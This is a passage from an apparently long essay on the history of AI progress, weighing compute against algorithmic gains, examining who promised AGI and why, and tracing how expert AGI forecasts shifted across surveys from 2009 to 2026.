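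Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, studied 123 systems over a much longer period and found slower growth. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. In a separate group of very large systems, which appeared from late 2015 on, it doubled about every ten months. Over five years, OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would multiply compute by about 200,000, compared with about 1,000 for a six-month doubling time. The slower rate is the better guide to the decade because OpenAI's series was short, followed only the record-holders and ended on an unusually large project. Growth has since continued at a similar pace, with *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) giving about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, or a doubling roughly every five months.

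Better chips cannot account for all of this growth. In *Interpreting AI Compute Trends*, Ryan Carey (2018) compared OpenAI's figures with the falling price of computing and found that the price was improving 4 to 12 times more slowly. The rest of the growth came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Carey concluded that growth at the rate OpenAI reported would soon become too expensive to continue.

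People drew opposite conclusions about AGI from these numbers. A common first reaction was that AGI must be nearer than anyone had thought, since compute was growing several times faster than Moore's law. Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, argued the reverse. He reasoned that researchers already knew what AI could do, so learning that it had taken far more compute than they realised should make them think each extra unit of compute produced less progress than they had assumed. This argument is sound for anyone who had been judging progress by results. It has less force for people who, like Kurzweil and Moravec, reasoned from the brain's computing power, because the same numbers showed them that training runs were getting close to a human lifetime's worth of calculation. OpenAI put AlphaGo Zero's training at nearly 2,000 petaflop-days, where a petaflop-day is the amount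 of computation a one-petaflop machine does in a day. If one petaflop is enough to match the brain, which Carlsmith thought more likely than not, that is about five years of human thinking, and AlphaGo Zero learned only Go from it.

### Measuring the contribution of research

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a system reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers usually measure it by fixing a level of performance and comparing how much compute each new method needs to reach it. If a new method needs a tenth as much as the old one, switching to it has the same effect as using the old method with ten times the compute, which researchers call a compute-equivalent gain of ten.

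Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, tracked how much compute was needed to match AlexNet's performance on ImageNet. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have cut the cost of training by a factor of 11. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to many image classifiers and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every nine months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They judged better algorithms roughly as important as more compute.

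These results do not differ greatly from the pattern before deep learning. In 2013, Katja Grace reviewed six areas of computing, including chess and factoring large numbers. AI Impacts summarises such estimates as algorithms contributing 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as hardware.

The two contributions multiply. METR (2025), a research group that tests AI systems, calls the product effective compute: the amount of extra compute a team would have needed to match a later model using the algorithms of the earlier date. Twice the compute and twice the efficiency make four times the effective compute. Here is what three years look like if compute doubles every six months, as Sevilla and colleagues found, and efficiency every nine, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimated:

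Compute: 36 ÷ 6 = 6 doublings, or 64 times

Algorithms: 36 ÷ 9 = 4 doublings, or 16 times

Effective compute: 64 × 16 = 1,024 times, or 10 doublings

Effective compute therefore doubles every 3.6 months, and algorithms account for 40 percent of the doublings. Across Erdil and Besiroglu's confidence interval, that share ranges from 19 to 60 percent. The example also mixes data on image classifiers with data on AI systems of all kinds, so it is only a rough guide.

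If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, cheaper chips account for 1.5 of the six doublings of compute, and larger budgets and longer training runs account for the other 4.5. On these assumptions, cheaper chips supplied 15 percent of the progress, larger budgets and longer runs 45 percent, and research 40 percent. Calling the first two together "hardware" is misleading, because most of their contribution came from spending more and training longer, not from improvements in chips.

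### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of this assumes that a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale, but recent work on language models suggests that for the most important algorithms this factor changes with scale.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They took a small modern transformer, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the individual gains came to a factor of 21.7 over an older type of network, but the measured total was only 7.9 because their effects partly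 overlap. Even after allowing generously for inventions they did not test, they could account for a factor of less than 100 at small scale.

They found most of the missing efficiency when they made the models bigger. They compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of sizes. Both make fewer errors as compute grows, but the transformer's errors fall faster. Suppose that the LSTM's avoidable error is a × C^(−α) at compute C, and the transformer's is b × C^(−β). If the transformer can match the LSTM with f times less compute, then b × (C/f)^(−β) = a × C^(−α), which gives:

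f = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

When α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. When β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain of about 77 times for the compute budgets of 2017.

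For 2023 budgets, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM. Switching to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of data, which researchers worked out in 2022, contributed another factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. All the other changes together contributed a factor of about 2.6.

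This is a long extrapolation, since the largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters and GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion. Other evidence is limited but points the same way. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also found that the biggest gains seem to come from advances that depend on large amounts of compute, though some methods help at any size, so researchers could still improve their models if the world's supply of compute stopped growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimated algorithmic progress from models' test results, could not test this because it had too few starting models spread over a wide enough range of compute.

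If the finding holds, the 60–40 split in the example above is partly misleading. Compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so a single invention from 2017 would have looked like steady algorithmic progress for years afterwards because people kept using it at larger scales. The rate of progress would also depend on which model is used as the baseline. Algorithms improved enormously between 2017 and 2023 relative to an LSTM, but much less relative to the first transformers. Current estimates are still uncertain, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year for improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

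### What researchers thought

AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers several times how much less progress they would have expected over the previous decade if one input had been scarcer. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports 59 to 71 answers for each input, and its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the questions.

| Imagined change over the past decade | Median progress lost, 2016 | Median progress lost, 2022 |
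|---|---|---|
| Cost of computing falls by a factor of 5, not 20 | 50% | 60% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% |

In 2016 the typical researcher thought cheap computing and better algorithms had mattered equally, and by 2022 computing was slightly ahead. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed a much larger group in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and computing again came first.

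The answers are strange if taken literally. On a logarithmic scale, a fivefold fall in cost is 54 percent of a twentyfold fall. Someone who believed that all progress came from cheaper computing, in proportion to the number of times its price halved, should therefore have answered 46 percent. Both medians are higher than that. Similarly, someone who gave algorithms all the credit would have answered 50 percent for them. Perhaps many respondents thought that every input was indispensable, so that a shortage of any one would have held back the rest. Or perhaps they misread the question, as Grace and colleagues suspected in 2023 because so many people answered exactly 0 or 100 percent. The sample answers in the 2016 questionnaire may also have influenced people, since they went up to 75 percent for computing but only to 20 percent for algorithms.

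In 2022, Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked more than 500 AI researchers in the United States what had caused the past decade's progress. Of these researchers, 59 percent strongly agreed that more compute had, 47 percent that data had, and 31 percent that better algorithms had. For the next decade, 53 percent strongly agreed that algorithms would cause progress, and 40 percent that compute would.

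The same researchers saw their own work differently. Ninety percent said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. With twice the budget, about half would first have hired people, and only about a fifth would first have bought computing power. Both views can be right, because a few very large projects may have driven the best-known advances while most researchers worked on problems that needed little compute.

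### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

The best-known argument for crediting compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay published in March 2019 by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Sutton wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and that 70 years of AI research showed this. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first. But the programs stop improving, and a simpler method that relies on search or learning overtakes them as computing gets cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In Go, AlphaGo Zero supports the argument especially well, because it trained without human games and still beat its predecessor, which had used them.

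Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), pointing out that people had put plenty of knowledge into the successes of deep learning. A network like AlexNet can recognise a cat anywhere in a picture without having to learn this from data, because its designers made it apply the same filters everywhere. Brooks also complained that such systems need vastly more examples than a child does, and that Moore's law was slowing. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, made a related objection about data. A program can play unlimited games of Go against itself because the rules provide a perfect simulator, but nobody has one for most of the real world. Where data is scarce, he argued, a program needs built-in knowledge.

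These objections limit Sutton's claim more than they refute it. The transformer has less built-in structure than the networks it replaced, and its advantage grew with scale, as Sutton would have predicted. But *The Bitter Lesson* does not treat hardware and research as alternatives. Someone still has to invent the general method, and Sutton's advice is about which inventions will last.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time executed instructions one at a time and were badly suited to neural networks. Graphics chips (GPUs), designed for video games, happened to suit them well. In 2012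 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to detect cats in video stills. A year later, researchers at Stanford trained a network of the same size on three machines with GPUs.

Hooker worried that other good ideas are now being passed over in the same way, and that reviving them is getting harder as companies design chips specially for today's neural networks. This is difficult to test, because an idea that runs badly on existing chips never gets the large trial that would show its worth. The transformer offers a partial test because it suited GPUs very well. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM by number of calculations rather than hours, and it still did better by a wide margin that grew with scale, so its fit with the hardware cannot be the whole explanation for its success. However, most of that margin appears only at scales that researchers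 could reach because the transformer ran so well on their chips.

### Whether the contrast is sound

The decade's progress depended on both hardware and research, so it is wrong to attribute it to "hardware rather than breakthroughs". Their contributions multiply, which means that neither achieves much without the other and that the success of the transformer, for example, can't be neatly divided between them. Researchers also chose their methods to suit the chips, Google designed chips to suit the methods, and the largest measured gain from any method depended on using it with a lot of compute.

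Some narrower questions can be answered, such as why the breakthrough in image recognition came in 2012 and not in the 1990s. AlexNet depended on cheap parallel chips and a million labelled photographs, which were not available earlier. In *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, described rebuilding LeCun's 1989 postcode reader in 2022. Training had originally taken three days, and a laptop now did it in about 90 seconds. With modern training methods and the original data, he cut the error rate by about 60 percent. He concluded that someone with his knowledge could have made that improvement in 1989 but not gone much further, because the next steps needed more data and a larger network than the computers of the day could handle.

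None of the five results needed a machine that matched the brain, and the first two needed only equipment that a university department or a small company could buy. The later ones depended increasingly on money. By 2019, GPT-2 and Sutton's essay had given people with short timelines a new reason for confidence. If the same method kept improving with scale, progress would depend less on someone having the right idea and more on how much companies were willing to spend.

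## Companies, governments and universities as sources of promises

Of those five results from 2012 to 2019, only AlexNet came from a university, and Google bought its inventors' small company within months. DeepMind, Google and OpenAI produced the rest. But those who produced the results, those who paid for research and those who promised general AI were often different people, and they were optimistic about different things.

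### Who produced the results

Universities released more notable machine-learning models than companies until 2014, and companies have led since, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), a yearly collection of statistics. The change may have taken a little longer, because *AI Trends in Depth*, a summary of the index by the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows the two level in 2016. In 2023 companies produced 51 notable models, universities 15 and joint teams 21. In 2025 companies produced 87 and universities one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Google, including DeepMind, released 191 between 2014 and 2025, more than twice as many as the three most productive universities combined.

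These counts cover only notable models, which the research group Epoch AI picks by hand because they set records, attracted many citations or mattered historically. It is still adding older ones. Each model is labelled by where its authors work, and it counts as a collaboration if at least 30 percent of them come from each side, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026). Universities were still the largest source of the 100 most cited AI papers each year when companies were making nearly 90 percent of the notable models, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025). Companies took over building large systems because these needed data, computing power and money that universities did not have.

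### The laboratories that promised general intelligence

Most of these companies did not promise AGI; such promises came mainly from two laboratories. The Google team that designed the transformer was trying to improve machine translation, and carmakers and IBM were selling products for specific tasks.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Its mission was to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". Google bought it for about £400 million in 2014, according to the BBC's *Researchers* (2020). At the time, DeepMind had no commercial product and had published its first Atari results only weeks earlier.

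OpenAI followed in December 2015, founded as a non-profit with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Its founding announcement described both the benefits of human-level AI and the damage it could do as hard to imagine. Its backers pledged $1 billion. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a 2024 post about a lawsuit Musk had brought, the company wrote that its founders had first planned to raise $100 million, and that Musk had urged them to announce a much bigger number to avoid sounding hopeless. By its account, the non-profit eventually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, far short of the $1 billion pledged.

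Talking about AGI helped these laboratories recruit. Experts in deep learning were scarce in the mid-2010s, and large companies were bidding for them. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, told *Wired* in 2016 that he had turned down offers of two or three times what he thought he was worth. A non-profit could not easily outbid these companies, but it could offer a more exciting goal.

The prospect of AGI also helped raise money, because it could justify investing in a laboratory with no product. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Altman told an audience that year that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money, and that it had made investors a "soft promise" to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how. When the audience laughed, he said he really believed it.

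None of this shows the founders were insincere. Legg had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" years before he had funding to build it. In 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up, he gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, as Belsunces Gonçalves notes, and he gave the same estimate in 2023. The incentives better explain why other people repeated the promise, and why it attracted so much money, than why the founders believed it.

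### What governments expected

Governments wanted economic growth and security from AI, and their published strategies mostly set general AI aside. In October 2016 the White House's National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little influence on current policy, because the best way to prepare for such distant risks was to work on existing safety, security and privacy problems. But it wanted officials to watch for milestones that might show general AI was getting closer.

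China's State Council was more ambitious. Its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017 aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan called for breakthroughs in brain-inspired computing and in machines that learn autonomously, which is closer to general AI than anything the American council asked for. But it set no date for AGI, and much of it is about uses such as manufacturing, farming, city management and defence.

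In Britain, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti reviewed the AI industry for the government in October 2017. They cited an estimate that AI could add £630 billion to the economy by 2035, and recommended more training and easier data sharing. A House of Lords committee published a broader inquiry in April 2018. Like the earlier review, it was almost entirely about narrow systems. Galanos concludes that governments came to understand AI as a narrow technical field with little connection to the old aim of replicating intelligence. Public funders had sometimes been bolder, as with the Human Brain Project, but did not promise AGI.

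Governments' growth figures were still optimistic promises. By making AI a national priority, governments probably also made it more respectable to talk about AI in general. This would have helped people who believed in AGI, even if the ministers announcing the strategies did not.

### What academics admitted

University researchers competed for smaller sums and made smaller promises. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019 and published their answers under pseudonyms, which may have made the specialists franker. They feared that hype would lead people to expect or dread more than researchers could deliver. Many also admitted exaggerating a little to win grants.

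One roboticist described a colleague, a psychologist, who wanted to try a small desktop robot with autistic children. Her group warned him not to promise speech recognition, because it did not yet work on children's voices. He then had to compete inside the university for permission to apply for the grant, and the reviewers, who were social scientists, would not approve his proposal unless he promised speech recognition. A construction engineer said that reviewers would reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it did not claim to be AI. An oceanographer was happier about the excitement, because it let him do basic research that he thought no company would pay for.

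Not all funders rewarded exaggeration. A specialist in conversational AI said that reviewers for Britain's engineering research council wanted to see a concrete method and objected when applicants oversold their work. She found the European Research Council more interested in visions, and had never managed to win one of its grants.

A researcher who had worked in AI during the 1980s defended the bold predictions of the field's founders. He thought they were "motivational statements", meant to make other people want to join in, and that it was unfair to treat them as forecasts. Carefully qualified statements would not have had the same effect. This motive also explains a good deal about DeepMind and OpenAI, but it does little to excuse bold predictions. An investor or politician who hears a date cannot know that the speaker meant it as encouragement, and the same researcher expected politicians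 to mistake encouragement about deep learning for a forecast.

Twenty-five interviews cannot show how common exaggeration was. The promises these researchers described were of working speech recognition or useful robots, and the roboticist doubted that most of her colleagues had any grand vision for AI. British universities contributed to the hype about AI, but this evidence suggests they contributed little to the belief that AGI was near.

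Universities and companies were also connected. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argues that much hype starts with researchers rather than reporters, and points out that many leading academics receive money from technology companies. Private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and investors who want quick returns reward researchers for overstating how new their work is. In one case, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on the ImageNet test and used the result in its marketing. Thais also objects to DeepMind's description of its Go program as learning "without human knowledge", because people who understood the game built it. This objection is less convincing, since the phrase mainly referred to the lack of human games in the program's training.

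### Promises with dates

The decade's narrower promises are useful for comparison because people could see whether they came true. Self-driving cars were the subject of the most promises with dates. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that the public would be able to use them within five years. Musk called autonomous driving almost a solved problem in 2015, and the next year he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021. In 2017 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that the industry could achieve self-driving "right now". In 2019 Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year.

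None of these promises was met as stated. Brin came closest, since Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022. In 2024, Thais still described safe and reliable autonomous vehicles as beyond the immediate horizon, but by 2026 such vehicles had reached mass-scale deployment with promising early safety records, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The engineers were right that the technology was possible, but they expected it several years too early.

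IBM's Watson did not recover in the same way. After it beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM promoted it as an adviser to doctors, especially on cancer. A university audit revealed in 2017 that the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had spent $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it without using it on patients. The following year, the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents describing unsafe and incorrect treatment advice from Watson's cancer system, which IBM had trained partly on invented patients. IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business in 2022. One of Galanos's interviewees explained the original excitement by saying that none of Watson's techniques was revolutionary, but IBM had the money and the collaborators to combine them in a system that no university could have built.

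### The winter that did not come

By the end of the decade some researchers thought the whole field was heading for a similar disappointment. The best-known warning came in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), in which Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, listed ten weaknesses of deep learning and suggested that it might be "approaching a wall". He wrote that it needed enormous numbers of examples, could not explain its answers, and failed when a problem differed from those it had trained on.

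Marcus had good evidence for the last point. In the 1990s, he had trained small networks to repeat whatever number they received, but showed them only even numbers. When he gave them 15, they answered 14. Newer systems had related problems. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested 16 programs that answered questions about a paragraph, and found that adding one irrelevant sentence to the paragraph cut average accuracy from 75 to 36 percent. Another team found that a program that excelled at the Atari game Breakout failed when they moved the paddle slightly. Marcus concluded that researchers would have to combine deep learning with other methods to reach AGI.

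He also warned that hype could bring on another AI winter, with a sharp fall in the whole field's popularity and funding, if driverless cars disappointed. Similar talk was common by early 2020. The BBC reported in January that researchers felt the field was entering a new phase, which several preferred to call an "AI autumn". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that certain companies with an interest in doing so had overhyped AI's abilities. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University described "a general feeling of plateau". People took AGI less and less seriously as the decade went on. In March, AIhub (2020), a website for the research community, published a discussion among seven experts on whether the field could avoid another winter.

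Driverless cars disappointed for years, but no AI winter followed. In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 88 percent of organisations were using AI by 2026, and the best score on a standard test of fixing software faults had risen from 60 percent to nearly 100 percent in a single year. Deep learning also did not stall where Marcus had expected it to. He had written that hardly anyone knew how to apply it to open-ended questions, such as how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, but within a few years language models were routinely answering questions like that.

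Some of the ten weaknesses he identified lasted longer. Models still need far more data than a child does, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, failed about one attempt in three in Stanford HAI's 2026 figures. His claim that deep learning needs help from other methods is harder to judge, because today's systems write and run ordinary computer code, but a neural network controls when they do so.

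In 2019, GPT-2 and Sutton's essay encouraged people who expected artificial general intelligence soon. But by 2020, many other researchers expected less than they had in 2016, because chatbots and self-driving cars had fallen short.

### Are promises of AGI impossible to check?

Critics of the AGI companies, such as Belsunces Gonçalves, think that "deep hype" lasts because nobody agrees on what counts as AGI, what people would use it for, when it will arrive or how it would make money. A laboratory that fails to deliver AGI as promised can change the definition, the use or the date, which the makers of a drug that does not work cannot easily do.

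Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capital makes this worse because it funds companies that have no profits yet but might grow enormously, which rewards them for promising more. Warnings of disaster also help, since they make the technology sound powerful and its makers sound responsible. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, made a similar case in 2025, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. Its example was Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who had dismissed worries about data centres' harmful effect on the climate by saying that people were not going to solve climate change by themselves anyway.

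The comparison with self-driving cars supports the critics up to a point. It was clear at the end of 2017 that no Tesla had driven itself across America, but there was no similar test for OpenAI's goal of AGI. Its 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and people can disagree about what counts as "most". The most precise definition made public is financial. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profits, a threshold that can be verified but has little to do with intelligence.

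The part about venture capital fits the 2020s better than the 2010s, when AGI's backers were mainly a few rich people and one very rich company. DeepMind took money from venture investors before Google bought it outright. OpenAI relied on donations for its first three years. The sums that Belsunces Gonçalves emphasises, $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023 and up to $40 billion from a group of investors in 2025, came after investors had seen ChatGPT.

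The strongest reply to the critics is that many of the promises can now be checked and some have come true. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers cannot solve efficiently even approximately. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November, also with the help of AI. In 2025 the AI Now Institute had relied on scholars who held that large models can only compress and remix what people have already made, a view that is now very hard to maintain. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof uses a completely new construction.

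Belsunces Gonçalves had also described AGI as a fiction rooted in speculation rather than scientific progress. After 2026 this no longer fairly describes the research. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof line by line. The promises to cure diseases or end scarcity would take years to test, and a system that can prove theorems may still be unable to do much other human intellectual work. The critics are therefore still partly right about AGI. In late 2024 people in the industry said it might be as little as two years away. Those two years have now passed, and whether the prediction came true depends on the definition of AGI.

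The critics' theory is also difficult to test, because almost anything a laboratory could say about AGI would count as deep hype, including an honest forecast. Saying that AGI is close creates urgency, saying that it is far away avoids accountability, and both hopes and fears attract investors. Legg's forecast, for example, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. It has a date, but because he gave even odds, it will not be wrong whether AGI arrives in 2027 or in 2040. A single forecast like that is nearly impossible to score, and judging whether experts were too optimistic requires many of them.

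## How expert forecasts moved

Since 2012, researchers have gathered large numbers of AGI forecasts, first by searching old publications and then by asking hundreds of people similar questions. These forecasts can be used to test whether experts came to expect general AI at an earlier date as the decade went on. The test should compare the years experts named rather than how long they expected to wait, because someone who said 2060 in both 2016 and 2022 had six fewer years to wait but had not changed their mind.

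### A database and a misread column

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint when the author gave a range.

The predictions often disagreed by fifty years, but the most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when it was made. Among the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 of 62 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. A wait of about 20 years is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work seem relevant and nobody can prove them wrong until late in their careers. Another theory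 holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

Armstrong and Sotala had other reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, and AGI forecasters have neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", progress that follows from enough work and money, from "insight", which people can hardly predict at all. Their example of an insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody could date. Forecasts based on computing power treat AGI as grind, usually without showing that it needs no new insight.

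The claim that experts and non-experts make the same predictions rested on a spreadsheet error. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. It did record how each person had arrived at a date, and one of the eight possible answers was "expert authority", which seems to have meant relying on an expert's intuition. Armstrong and Sotala apparently took it to mean that the person was an expert, since 62 predictions had that label and they reported the same number of experts. They therefore counted Ben Goertzel as a non-expert and Brad Darrach, the *Life* journalist who reported Minsky's disputed forecast, as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups.

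Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted the predictions again by type of author. Among AGI researchers, 54 percent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers, 47 percent among futurists and 13 percent among everyone else. Half of the last group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead.

The corrected figures show a large gap within the field. People who think AGI is feasible soon are more likely to work on it, so a survey's result depends heavily on how many of them it includes. Experts still disagreed widely and many had already been wrong, so the correction does not show that they forecast well. The database ends in 2012 and covers only people who chose to publish a prediction, so it also cannot show a trend over the 2010s.

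### The surveys

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom collected forecasts from four groups of people between November 2012 and May 2013, receiving 170 responses to 549 invitations. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median respondent gave it a 10 percent chance of existing by 2022, a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075.

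One group strongly influenced the 2040 date. People who had attended AGI conferences in Oxford gave 72 of the 170 responses, and their median was 2040. The median was 2048 for participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for both members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in the field. The last two groups are closer to the mainstream, though only 26 and 29 of their members answered.

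Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, allowing several choices. Of the respondents, 47.9 percent chose cognitive science, 39.6 percent artificial neural networks and 37.3 percent faster computing hardware. Almost a third chose methods that nobody had yet discovered. In the AGI group, 46 percent chose simulating a whole brain, but none of the most cited authors did. AlexNet had won only months earlier, and these experts evidently did not see either hardware or neural networks as the obvious way forward.

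In 2016 Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers, 21 percent of those they contacted. They used a stricter definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10 percent chance within nine years. Grace and colleagues compared this result with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, who asked nearly the same question and got median dates of 2061 from AI experts and 2065 from roboticists.

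*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late 2019 survey of researchers from the same two conferences. The survey was the first to ask some of the same people again. New respondents gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. Among the 49 people whose answers could be matched with those from 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people this change was not statistically significant.

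Grace's team repeated its survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. The forecast date for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey.

The most recent survey comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers who answer new questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people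 with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, gave a median date of 2047.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were dating | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | AI that passes a Turing test | 2040 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
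| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 responses from four groups | Machines that do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 machine-learning researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 machine-learning researchers | Machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
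| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 machine-learning researchers | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | A standing panel of experts | Most panellists agree that affordable AI outperforms top professionals at 90% of their non-physical tasks | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

### When the dates moved

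The forecast date in the table moves from 2040 or 2050 to about 2060 in the first half of the decade, but the standard also became much harder to meet, so the later date may not mean that experts had become more pessimistic about timing. A machine that equals a typical person in most professions should arrive well before one that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The surveys from 2016 to 2022 are easier to compare, and they show almost no movement. The 2019 result suggests a slight delay, because Zhang and colleagues used an easier standard than Grace's team had and still got nearly the same date. The people they asked twice also moved toward later dates, though there were only 49 of them. In the 19 surveys they reviewed, going back to 1972, most of the earlier forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but most of those since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070.

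AGI enthusiasts did not shorten their timelines much either. The median forecast at their conference was 2040 in both 2009 and 2012, although the first group was predicting when AI would pass a Turing test and the second when it would reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

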